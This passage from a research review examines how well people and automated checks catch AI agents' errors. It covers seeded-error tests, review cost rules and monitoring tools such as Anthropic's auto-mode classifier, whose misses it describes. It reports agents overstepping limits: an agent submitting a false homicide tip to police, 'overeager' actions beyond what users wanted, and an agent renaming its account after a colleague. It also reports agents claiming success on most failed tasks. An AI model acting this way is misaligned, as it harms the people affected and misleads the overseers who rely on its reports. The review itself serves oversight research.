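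Participants avoided the manipulation more often as supervisors than on their own in ten of the 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. Much of the credit belongs to Operator, however. When the researchers tested it without a supervisor, it avoided the manipulation in 11 tasks and stopped to ask the user in the remaining five. The supervisor's judgement therefore mattered most in these five:

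| Manipulative design | Avoided by people working alone | Avoided by people supervising |
|---|---|---|
| **Box already ticked** | 33% | 80% |
| **Confusingly worded question** | 45% | 82% |
| **Pressure to disclose information** | 25% | 50% |
| **Important information disguised** | 20% | 33% |
| **Optional registration that looks compulsory** | 40% | 25% |

Each percentage is based on about 11 people, so the figures are very uncertain. Supervisors often avoided a manipulation without recognising it, by objecting when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Every website was manipulative, so the study did not measure how often the same caution would have interrupted harmless work.

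Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they supervised and 59% of those they did themselves. Some said they had looked only at the product the agent chose. A supervisor who does this may notice that the agent clicked the wrong button but miss a better option elsewhere on the page.

Tang and colleagues gave their supervisors favourable conditions. The supervisors watched one agent at a time, with no other work to do, and the agent asked them for confirmation at some sensitive moments. The results therefore reflect both watching and approving, and they are weak evidence of how someone would perform after hours of watching an agent that never asks for confirmation.

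Supervisors were busier in a small study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. Twelve employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at once with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system whose agent browses the web. In one task, the agent had to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

Ten of the 12 completed attempts at this task were wrong. In six of them, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed the estimate, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed the family did not live in Washington state, whose residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed this. The system had prompted one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

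### Checking finished work

Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people each use a coding agent for six short programming tasks. The agent's first solution was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which the checks did not reveal. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

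Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. If we include four more that they recognised but failed to fix, they caught 45%. Rarity probably does not explain the misses, because half of the solutions that passed the checks were wrong.

Most participants did not simply accept the code either. In one task, the program was supposed to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the problem. A better test was to enter a charge and a refund of the same amount, which should have cancelled out. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got with each silent defect:

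| What participants did | Number of silent defects (out of 71) |
|---|---|
| **Made any check beyond the required one** | 65 |
| **Checked for a problem specific to the task** | 40 |
| **Produced evidence that exposed the defect** | 35 |
| **Recognised the defect from this evidence** | 30 |
| **Fixed it** | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The largest drop is from cases where they made any check to cases where they made a relevant one. In 23 cases, they did no more than rerun an example or ask the agent to check its own code. Counting how often supervisors run tests would therefore overstate how carefully these participants checked.

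Their confidence was also a poor guide to whether they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they resolved one. The time they took was a better guide. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes when they missed a defect and 10.8 minutes when they recognised one, although some of the extra time presumably went on fixing the code.

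Programming skill seemed to help. The six beginners resolved 17% of their silent defects, while the seven advanced programmers resolved 57%. Experience with AI agents was not clearly associated with success. Success rates varied even more between defects, from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so a different selection of defects could have produced a very different overall result.

After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed in fuller tests. Participants had resolved 10 of 36 silent defects before this feedback and 18 of 35 afterwards. They made additional checks about as often as before, but those checks were more likely to expose the defect, and participants interpreted the results better. They had learned from the feedback that code could pass the checks and still be wrong, much as reviewers in the code-review experiment learned from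 the warning that there was something to find. Practice may also have contributed, and its effect can't be separated from that of the feedback because everyone received feedback before the second set of tasks.

Participants also resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure makes people more careful for a short time, and that one success may be enough to restore their trust. That would fit the research on complacency but does not explain these numbers very well. Participants resolved about 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in a set of tasks. If their extra care had merely worn off, the catch rate should have returned to about 39% instead of falling to 9%.

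The 1 in 11 figure comes from only six people. The gap remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but such a small group could easily have been unusual in some other way. The improvement after feedback is better supported because it involved all the participants.

In one study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 people used three kinds of summary to judge an agent's answers to questions it had researched on the web. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each kind of summary came with different questions, which may explain some of the difference.

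The researchers then built a display around the list of requirements and assumptions and linked each entry to the agent's full record. Another 12 people used this display for four answers and the ordinary record for four others. They could search the web themselves and had about five minutes for each answer. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Ordinary record | New display |
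|---|---|---|
| **Wrong answers rejected** | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| **Correct answers accepted** | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| **Average time to reject a wrong answer** | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| **Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer** | 3.6 out of 7 | 4.8 out of 7 |

Overall accuracy was slightly higher with the new display (77% versus 73%), but only because people judged correct answers more accurately. People who found an error found it sooner with the new display, but those who missed one were more confident that the answer was right. The experiment used so few answers that it could have failed to detect a moderate improvement in the catch rate.

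The display showed a green tick beside each requirement that the agent had met by its own account. This may have encouraged false confidence, because the agent could have failed to meet a requirement that had a tick. Several participants accepted wrong answers because the agent's approach seemed reasonable. A sensible plan is some evidence of a correct answer, but it doesn't show that the agent carried out each step properly.

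### A false tip to the police

In these experiments, people examined the agent's work before or soon after the agent finished it. In ordinary use, a mistake can go unnoticed for months. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On one page, from a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the agent submitted a form indicating that it might have information about a case.

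Philadelphia police did not know that Anthropic's Claude had sent them a false homicide tip until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic itself took more than two months to discover what the agent had done, according to a TechCrunch report cited in Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

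The tip was an escaped error because the agent had already submitted the form by the time Anthropic found it. It seems to have done little harm, but that was because of how the website handled it rather than any supervision of the agent. One incident cannot show how common such errors are, and errors that nobody discovers go unreported.

Checking the agent's records sooner would have shortened the delay, but to prevent the error, someone would have had to intervene before the agent submitted the form. A supervisor watching the run would have had to notice the police site among a series of random pages. Requiring approval for every form would have shown the supervisor this one, probably along with many harmless ones.

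## How many errors get through as agents become more reliable and do more work?

People tend to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, and they may check less once a system has proved reliable. A better agent can therefore end up with worse supervision. The number of errors that take effect is:

escaped errors = number of actions × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

The error rate here is the prevalence of errors among the agent's actions. The table uses illustrative rates to compare two agents over 1,000 actions each.

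| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Error rate** | 5% | 0.5% |
| **Catch rate** | 70% | 30% |
| **Errors made** | 50 | 5 |
| **Errors caught** | 35 | 1.5 |
| **Errors escaped** | 15 | 3.5 |

The newer agent's supervisor catches far fewer errors, yet the number that escape falls by about three-quarters. Even if the supervisor stopped checking, only five errors would escape. If the number of actions stays the same and the new error rate is below the old escape rate (here 5% × 30% = 1.5%), fewer errors will escape however weak the checking becomes.

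If the error rate fell only to 2%, more errors would escape than before if people caught fewer than 25% of them. The paid testers who supervised Claude Code caught about 14%, and at that rate 17 errors would escape.

People are also likely to give more work to more reliable agents. If the newer agent takes 10,000 actions instead of 1,000, and people still catch 30% of its errors, 35 errors get through. That is more than twice the older agent's total, which the newer agent would match at about 4,300 actions.

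Whether the larger total is worse depends on whether the work would have been done anyway. The older agent would have let 150 errors through in 10,000 actions, even with a supervisor who kept up. But if a company gives the newer agent work that nobody would otherwise have done, the additional errors that get through are new harm, and the benefits of the work have to outweigh it.

### More actions for each supervisor

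A supervisor with ten times as many actions to check and no extra time may not keep catching 30% of errors. They could check only one action in ten as carefully as before, which would lower the overall catch rate to 3% and let about 48 errors through instead of 35. If they instead checked every action in a tenth of the time, they would catch about 3.5% of errors under the random-search formula for inspectors.

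*Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) describes an invented refund system in which 1% of the agent's actions are unsafe. Staff can review 600 actions a day, and they catch 85% of the unsafe actions they review. During a pilot with 300 actions a day, they review everything. At the planned volume of 1,644 actions a day, they can review only 36%, so they catch 31% of all unsafe actions.

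In this example, the volume of work grows 5.5-fold, but the number of unsafe actions that get through grows 25-fold, from about one every two days to about 11 a day. Once the reviewers reach their limit, they catch about five unsafe actions a day no matter how many the agent takes, so almost every additional one gets through.

The pilot would not reveal this problem. Each unsafe action that gets through costs $200, and the company accepts losses of up to $300,000 a year. At the pilot's volume, losses would stay below that limit even if the reviewers caught nothing. At full volume, the reviewers would have to catch 75% of unsafe actions to keep losses within the limit, which would take 1,451 reviews a day.

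If the company requires approval for every action, its backlog grows by 1,044 actions a day. The effect was milder at the software company where pull requests tripled. He et al. report that changes there took longer to get through the process, and that the company began to let software approve some of them. *Queue & AI* (2026) takes such delays into account when weighing whether review is worthwhile, so a draft that would be worth checking on a quiet day may not be worth checking when other work is waiting.

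Extra requests might also make a reviewer worse at handling the important ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 actions and then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer received all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. That fell to 42% when an automatic guard approved the 36% of actions that looked safest. But this result follows from the assumed fatigue, and the English mammogram readers showed no decline that steep over 200 cases.

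### When the remaining errors are the costly ones

Counting escapes gives every error the same weight. Suppose the newer agent has stopped making most minor mistakes but makes serious ones as often as before, and the serious ones are hard to spot. The illustrative figures below match the two agents' totals in the first table.

| Per 1,000 actions | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Minor errors, costing $10 each** | 49, of which 70% caught | 4, of which 35% caught |
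| **Serious errors, costing $10,000 each** | 1, of which 70% caught | 1, of which 10% caught |
| **Errors escaped** | 15 | 3.5 |
| **Expected loss from escapes** | about $3,150 | about $9,030 |

Three-quarters fewer errors get through, but the expected loss nearly triples. The rule about weaker checking has to hold for each kind of error separately. It fails here for serious errors because the agent still makes them in 0.1% of actions, and the old escape rate for them was only 0.03%.

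There is little evidence on how the mix of errors changes as agents improve, but there is some on how common high-stakes actions are. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million actions that agents took through the company's public interface. Only 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, so they may be least involved where mistakes are hardest to spot. However, people who are involved don't necessarily catch errors, and Anthropic used its own model to classify the actions.

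Restoring an agent to an earlier state fixes only some of its errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague a question in a company's chat. It renamed its own account after the colleague, sent the question to somebody else and waited for a reply until the run ended. Restoring the agent would not have changed the account's name back. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs that an AI model analysed for the study. In most of the others, the agent had a faulty plan or policy that it would have followed again.

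### When is a review worth its cost?

Without review, the expected loss from an action is its error rate multiplied by the loss an error causes. Review removes the share of that loss given by the catch rate, but it takes time and sometimes holds up correct work. Reviewing an action therefore pays when:

error rate × catch rate × loss prevented > cost of review + expected cost of false alarms

The expected loss from false alarms is the share of actions that are correct, times the false-alarm rate, times the loss from each false alarm.

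*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent rule without false alarms. An even simpler version, which *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) traces to work by Murphy in 1977, is to review whenever the probability of an error exceeds the cost of review divided by the loss it prevents. That version assumes the reviewer catches every error, so if the reviewer catches only 14% of them, the probability has to be about seven times as high before review is worthwhile.

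The next table applies the full rule to a routine edit of an easily restored file and to the permanent deletion of a customer database. All the inputs are illustrative, including the reviewer's cost of $60 an hour.

| | Routine edit | Permanent deletion |
|---|---|---|
| **Error rate** | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| **Catch rate** | 30% | 30% |
| **Loss prevented by a catch** | $20 | $50,000 |
| **Expected benefit of review** | $0.03 | $75 |
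| **Cost of review** | $0.17 (10 seconds) | $5 (5 minutes) |
| **Expected cost of false alarms** | $0.02 (2% of correct edits, $1 each) | $1 (5% of correct deletions, $20 each) |
| **Net result of review** | Loses $0.16 | Gains $69 |

Reviewing the routine edit would save at most $0.10, which is less than the review costs, even if the reviewer caught every error. Reviewing the deletion would be worth the cost even if the reviewer caught only 3% of errors. But the errors that escape review would still cost an average of $175 per deletion. A backup that made the deletion reversible could be worth much more than the review.

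As agents improve, catching each error through review costs more. In the comparison of the older and newer agents, the error rate fell tenfold, but catches per 1,000 reviews fell 23-fold because reviewers also caught a smaller share of the errors. At $0.17 a review, the cost of catching one error rises from about $5 to about $111.

False alarms also matter more when errors are rare. *The More the Better?* (2026) compared a team of AI agents with a single agent at finding defects in financial memos. The team generally caught more defects but also raised more false alarms. At the share of defects in the test memos, the team was worth using if a miss was more than 0.4 to 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm, depending on the model. If only 1–5% of the items had defects, this threshold would be roughly 10 to 60 times higher. The same calculation applies to human checkers.

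The rule above treats each action separately, although one error can lead to others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a term for harm that spreads through later unreviewed actions. With this term, some review can be worthwhile even when the expected harm from a single unreviewed action is less than the cost of a review. In one of the paper's illustrative cases, that harm is a third of the cost of review, and the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions. The model assumes that review prevents all harm, so it overstates the benefit of review.

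Errors seem to have time to spread. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the error typically entered 18% of the way through, long before the failure became visible. They did not include successful runs, so their sample cannot show how often an early error does no damage.

### Which decisions should people make?

If an AI system can indicate which of its answers are doubtful, people can review only those instead of reviewing everything or nothing. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) tested this in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* with 1,501 American adults, who judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. The participants could search the web, and they saw OpenAI's GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had calibrated these estimates so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated at 70% were true.

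Participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as if they had followed the model (73.3%). But they did better than the model on some statements and worse on others. When the model gave a 50% probability that a statement was true, they were right 62% of the time. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often if they had followed it. They spent about 40% less time on statements the model rated as certain to be true than on those it rated at 50%.

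The best policy was therefore to let the model decide when it was confident and to send the rest to people. In a second experiment, this policy got 74.9% of statements right, compared with 72.3% when people made the final decision on all of them. Hiding the model's estimates from people on the statements they received made almost no difference (74.7%), so nearly all the benefit came from dividing up the work.

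Agarwal and colleagues then used the participants' responses to predict what would happen with a better model. The table compares GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, which could search the web.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy if the model decides everything** | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| **Share of statements best sent to people** | 45.5% | 13.9% |
| **Gain from sending them** | 2.3 points | 0.4 points |

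If people had the final say on every statement, Sol's accuracy would drop from 86.4% to 83.0%. This prediction assumes that people would respond to Sol's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's. The participants were amateurs, and experts might contribute more.

The policy maximises the number of correct answers, which is reasonable when all mistakes cost the same. For an agent's actions, the confidence needed to skip review should depend on what an error would cost. In the permanent deletion example, if the agent is 99.9% sure that it is right and that estimate is well calibrated, a review costing about $6 still prevents an average of $15 in losses when the reviewer catches 30% of errors. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) recommends that, when review time is limited, reviewers choose the cases with the largest expected saving and stop when no remaining review would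 save money.

How much review an agent needs also depends on whether its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on questions about patients' medical records. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. For agent and clinicians together to reach 76% accuracy, clinicians had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

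### How many seeded errors does a test need?

All these calculations depend on the catch rate, which a company can estimate by planting errors. A perfect score on a small test proves less than it seems to. If a supervisor's true miss rate is m, the probability that they catch all of n seeded errors is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect score at 95% confidence:

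m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

By the "rule of three", a supervisor who catches all 30 seeded errors could still miss nearly 10% of such errors. Medical researchers use the same rule when a trial finds no cases of a side effect, as *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains.

Srivastava gives exact numbers for showing that a catch rate is at least 90% or 95%:

| Catch rate to show | Seeded errors needed if none is missed | If one is missed | If three are missed |
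|---|---|---|---|
| **At least 90%** | 29 | 46 | 76 |
| **At least 95%** | 59 | 93 | 153 |

Relying on natural errors would take much longer. If 1% of actions are wrong, a company would need 7,211 actions to have a 95% chance of seeing 59 errors, and someone would have to identify every error among them.

Low catch rates are also slow to measure. To estimate a rate of around 30% to within five percentage points, a company needs to plant about 320 errors. If it plants one in every 200 actions, to keep errors fairly rare, the test takes about 65,000 actions, or more than 100 days for a team that reviews 600 a day. These rates are illustrative. Planting errors more often would shorten the test but make the errors easier to catch.

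The result also applies only to the conditions under which it was measured. If reviewers catch every error when they check 300 actions a day, that is weak evidence that they would do the same at 1,644. Under Srivastava's framework, a company can't claim the catch rate from a pilot test at a larger volume unless it has justified and tested the assumption that the rate carries over.

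## Which changes raise the catch rate?

Planting errors can raise the catch rate as well as measure it, because it makes errors more common. Other changes include giving people a more active part in the work, showing them only suspicious items, or having them make a judgment before they see the machine's judgment. Researchers have tried few of these changes on people who supervise AI agents, so much of the evidence comes from airports, flight simulators and laboratory search tasks.

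### Making errors less rare

Many countries require airports to use Threat Image Projection (TIP), which adds the X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who spots the threat learns immediately that it was artificial. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which threat detection rose at airports that adopted TIP, compared with airports that had not. But the airports may have differed in other ways, and screeners' results are classified, so outsiders cannot check how much TIP helps.

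Becker and colleagues tested the principle with students who searched for a T or an O among similar shapes. Of 150 ordinary displays, 30 contained a target, and the students normally found 68.7% of these targets. When the experimenters scattered 50 more displays, all with targets, among the ordinary ones, the students found 74.4% of the original 30 targets, or fewer than two more than before.

Planting on that scale would be too expensive for most employers, but where errors are very rare, even a few planted ones make them much more common. If one action in 1,000 is wrong and a company plants nine more errors in every 1,000, errors become about ten times as common. By the formula for the best criterion, an observer with a sensitivity (d′) of 2.5 who wants to maximize correct verdicts should then catch 28% of errors instead of 6.5%, while wrongly flagging only about 0.1% of correct actions.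 Few experiments have used targets this rare, so real reviewers might not respond as strongly.

A company can also concentrate the planted errors in short bursts. Wolfe and colleagues tried this in 2007 with a simulated baggage search, described in Chen and Howe's *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016). Volunteers searched 1,000 bags, 2% of which contained a weapon, without learning whether their answers were right. At intervals they also searched bursts of 40 bags, ten bursts in all, where half the bags contained a weapon and the volunteers received feedback. With the bursts, they no longer missed a larger share of weapons when weapons were rare than when they were common. But they also raised more false alarms, and they had 40% more bags to search.

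Newly trained airport screeners improved too. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that they spotted banned objects more often in a set of bags that contained many, and still did better in a final set where such objects were rare again. Practice may have contributed, since that set came last. Chen and Howe note that the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen items. Yan's participants took eight seconds per decision. At that pace, a supervisor would need about five minutes to review a burst of 40 requests from an agent, and the benefit might not last much longer than that.

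Finding more planted errors does not guarantee finding more real ones. In another experiment by Becker and colleagues, students who saw planted targets of only one kind, either T or O, found more ordinary targets of that kind but no more of the other. Eye tracking in a further experiment may explain this. Students tended to look first at shapes resembling the kind planted most often, but they did not examine more of each display. A company that plants dangerous deletions in an agent's work may therefore make its reviewers better at noticing deletions but not leaked passwords.

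Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted errors by some irrelevant sign. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) points out that TIP images sometimes look unrealistic because of visible flaws or implausible scenarios. Screeners who learned to spot the flaws would score well without catching more real weapons. A company could check for this by showing reviewers a mix of planted errors and real past ones and asking them which are planted.

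Planting may simply make people flag more of everything. Chen and Howe compared it with double reading in a laboratory version of breast screening, keeping the workload equal. Either two students searched each image, or one student did and also searched many images with planted tumours, which raised the share of images with a tumour from 4% to 44%. When the tumours were hard to tell from the background, planting probably raised the catch rate, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and students got no better at distinguishing tumours from the background. That many false alarms would be unacceptable in cancer screening, but they may be tolerable when people review an agent's commands, if refusing a harmless command wastes only a few seconds.

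Simpler attempts to make people search harder have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes in 2007, including forcing people to respond more slowly, and that only the bursts raised detection. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* reports six experiments in which showing people where they had looked had essentially no benefit. Becker and colleagues describe the more promising idea of asking people which item most resembled the target instead of whether a target was present. The prevalence effect disappeared, but it came back when people then had to decide whether the item they had picked was a target.

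Telling people which kind of error to look for can help them catch many more of them, at least in code review, where it more than quadrupled the catch rate for security flaws.

### Keeping people involved

People who have stopped checking a reliable machine may catch more of its failures after doing its job for a while. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in 1996 with three half-hour sessions in a flight simulator. Participants steered and managed fuel while an automatic routine monitored the engine gauges. For the first 40 minutes, they caught few of the routine's failures. Some participants then monitored the gauges themselves for ten minutes with the routine switched off. After it took over again, these participants caught significantly more of its failures. This worked whether the experimenters returned the task to everyone in a group or only to people who had been doing badly.

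The participants went without automation for ten minutes in an hour and a half. Taking work back from an AI agent could use much more time, because an agent may finish in minutes what would take a programmer a day. A team could limit the lost time by having programmers make only an occasional small change by hand, which might also slow the loss of skill that Bainbridge predicted. The simulator experiment did not test whether small changes would be enough to raise the catch rate, since its participants took back the whole monitoring task.

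Rest is a less expensive way to raise the catch rate. It fully restored observers' performance in Mackworth's Clock Test, but studies of mammogram readers and baggage screeners suggest that it helps less when people already set their own pace.

### Showing people only suspicious actions

Planting adds errors to what people see. An automated filter removes correct work instead, so that a larger share of what remains is wrong.

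Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes one such filter. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit the user's project without a check. A classifier checks most other actions in two stages. The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons at more length and makes the final decision. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse cannot affect the result.

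Anthropic evaluated the classifier in March 2026 on ordinary actions, on artificial attempts to leak data, and on real "overeager" actions, in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted:

| | Ordinary actions blocked (of 10,000) | Overeager actions missed (of 52) | Artificial leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First stage alone** | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| **Both stages** | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

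The second stage removes 95% of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. For overeager actions, the second stage makes the classifier better at separating dangerous actions from ordinary ones (sensitivity rises from about 2.9 to 3.6), but the classifier also requires more evidence before it blocks an action (the criterion rises from about −0.1 to 0.9).

The test included only 52 overeager actions, so the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. It may also be higher than the measured rate, because the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic collected these cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later.

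In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a pull request has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Users know what they meant, so they could probably catch many of these mistakes, but they get no chance to refuse actions that the classifier allows.

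The main weakness of any filter is that a person who reviews only its flags cannot catch what it misses. If the filter catches 83% of dangerous actions and the person confirms 90% of its correct flags, together they catch 75%, and even a perfect reviewer could not raise that above 83%. Both figures are far above the 14% that Anthropic's testers caught by themselves, but Anthropic warns that the classifier is no substitute for careful human review where the stakes are high.

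A filter can also send people mostly false alarms. The next table applies the classifier's error rates to 10,000 actions, assuming a person reviews every flag.

| Dangerous actions among the 10,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct | Dangerous actions nobody sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **100** | 83 | 40 | 68% | 17 |
| **10** | 8.3 | 40 | 17% | 1.7 |
| **1** | 0.8 | 40 | 2% | 0.2 |

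In the last row, dangerous actions are about as rare among the flagged actions as weapons were in Wolfe's baggage search, so the reviewer is again subject to the prevalence effect. Claude Code avoids most of these reviews by sending the refusal back to the agent, which can usually find a safer way to do the task. It stops and asks the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

Checking a random sample of the allowed actions would reveal few of the filter's misses. In the middle row, someone would have to read nearly 6,000 allowed actions to find a dangerous one, even if they recognised it immediately. Planted errors are a more practical test.

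People do not necessarily judge items better when they have fewer to review. In Yan's experiment, people did not block a larger share of the overreaching requests when an automated reviewer had already cleared some of the harmless ones.

### Alarms during a run

An alarm could call a person to an agent's work while there is still time to intervene. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, tested one on an agent that carried out 361 tasks on a desktop computer. The agent failed 71 tasks and reported success in 64 of those failures, so its own reports gave little warning. The alarm instead looks for signs of difficulty, such as unusual changes on the screen or phrases like "not working" in the agent's reasoning. After each step t, it updates a running score:

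W(t) = max(0, W(t − 1) + S(t) − 0.5)

S(t) measures how far the agent's behaviour departs from that of successful runs. The alarm sounds when W reaches a threshold. Kumar and colleagues set this threshold using only successful runs, to limit false alarms. With a threshold of about 17, the alarm caught 42% of the failures, typically 31 steps before the run ended, and sounded in 6.6% of the successful runs. A simpler alarm based only on how much text the agent had produced caught 34% of the failures at a similar false-alarm rate.

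The alarm misses failures that happen quickly because the score has to build up. If S is 1.5 at every step, W rises by one point per step and takes 17 steps to reach the threshold. The alarm caught 61% of failures in tasks that used several applications, but only 22% in web browsing and none in document editing. The alarm also cannot detect an agent that smoothly carries out a mistaken plan.

About a fifth of the tasks failed, so most of the alarms were correct. If only 1% had failed, about 94% of the alarms would have been false at the same error rates.

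Kumar and colleagues had a stronger AI model, rather than a person, respond to the alarms. They reran 70 of the failed tasks with a more sensitive threshold. The alarm sounded in 38, and the agent succeeded in 23. They also reran 46 tasks that the agent had originally completed but that would have set off the alarm, and eight of these failed. The net gain was 15 tasks out of 361. Some of the changes were probably due to chance, since an agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next.

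### AI reviewers for finished code

Some software teams use an AI reviewer to decide which code changes to accept. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude models on 90 changes that AI agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the usual tests, but stricter tests and a closer reading showed that 55 were wrong. The models reviewed each change at low, medium and high effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers.

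| Reviewer and effort | Wrong changes caught (of 55) | Correct changes rejected (of 35) | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Opus 5.5, low** | 33% | 6% | $0.044 |
| **Opus 5.5, medium** | 53% | 6% | $0.095 |
| **Opus 5.5, high** | 55% | 6% | $0.120 |
| **Sonnet 5.5, high** | 51% | 9% | $0.047 |
| **Haiku 5.5, high** | 49% | 11% | $0.008 |

Even the best setting approved 45% of the wrong changes. Some of these approvals may have been reasonable, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original problem report may not have asked for the behaviour that the stricter test checks. The report clearly asked for that behaviour in six cases, and Opus at high effort caught five of them. But Opus 5.5 itself judged what the reports had asked for, after the results were known, and six cases are too few for a reliable catch rate.

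Across all the settings, the AI reviewers described a defect in 111 of their 290 approvals of wrong changes. People who read the comments as well as the verdicts might therefore catch many more errors, but they would have to read the comments on every approved change, which is much of the work the AI reviewer was supposed to save.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

People who see a machine's result before judging a case themselves may repeat its mistakes, as the NHS mammogram readers seem to have done. Recording their own judgement first should prevent this. The German screening programme's successful safety-net alerts appeared only after a radiologist had judged the case normal, but no one compared them with alerts shown from the start. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, hiding the model's estimates made almost no difference to overall accuracy.

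Requiring people to judge cases without seeing the machine's answer uses up the time the machine was supposed to save. In the German programme, radiologists typically spent about half as long on cases the AI had tagged as normal as on untagged ones. If they had to judge the tagged cases without seeing the tag, and took as long as on the others, their reading time for those cases would nearly double. So it makes most sense to require an unaided verdict only where a mistake would be serious.

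Anthropic found that its classifier did worse on overeager actions when it could also see the agent's messages and the results of the agent's actions. The same may be true of people, so a supervisor could put off reading an agent's own account of its work and first write down, for instance, which files the agent ought to change.

Having an answer in mind can also mislead a reviewer. Shen and colleagues found that Opus often remembered the official solution to a Django problem. When Opus drew on this memory in a review, it approved 71% of wrong changes, compared with 46% in other reviews. It may have accepted changes because they resembled the solution it remembered, although those changes may also have been harder to judge.

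A second AI reviewer also tends to miss the errors that the first one missed. Opus at medium effort approved 26 wrong changes, and Haiku at high effort caught only five of them. If their misses had been unrelated, Haiku would have caught about 13. In the nuclear engineers' formula, this corresponds to a dependence weight of about 0.6, close to the value for Anthropic's testers and classifier. Running the changed code on new inputs would provide different evidence and may help more than another review of the same code.

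### Matching the remedy to the cause

The last column of this table shows whether anyone appears to have tested the remedy on people supervising AI agents.

| Remedy | Cause of misses it addresses | Strength of the evidence | Tested on agent supervision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scattered seeded errors with feedback** | Rarity | Moderate in the laboratory; weak at airports | Partly: people caught more defects after learning what they had missed, but there was no comparison group |
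| **Bursts of frequent errors** | Rarity | Moderate, but short-lived and with more false alarms | Never |
| **Naming the kind of error to look for** | Not thinking of the error | Strong for security flaws in code review | Never |
| **Returning the task to the person** | Complacency | One flight-simulator experiment | Never |
| **Rest and self-paced work** | Time on watch | Strong for rest in the laboratory; weak in real jobs | Never |
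| **Automated filter** | Rarity and too much to review | Good for the filter's own catch rate; weak for the people who use it | Yes, in one small study, with no gain in people's catch rate |
| **Alarm during a run** | Not watching at the right moment | One study, in which an AI model responded to the alarms | Never |
| **AI review of finished code** | Too much to review | One study of the AI reviewers alone; an older model's reviews did not help people find more | Never for an agent's actions |
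| **Judging before seeing the machine's answer** | Automation bias | Mixed | Never |
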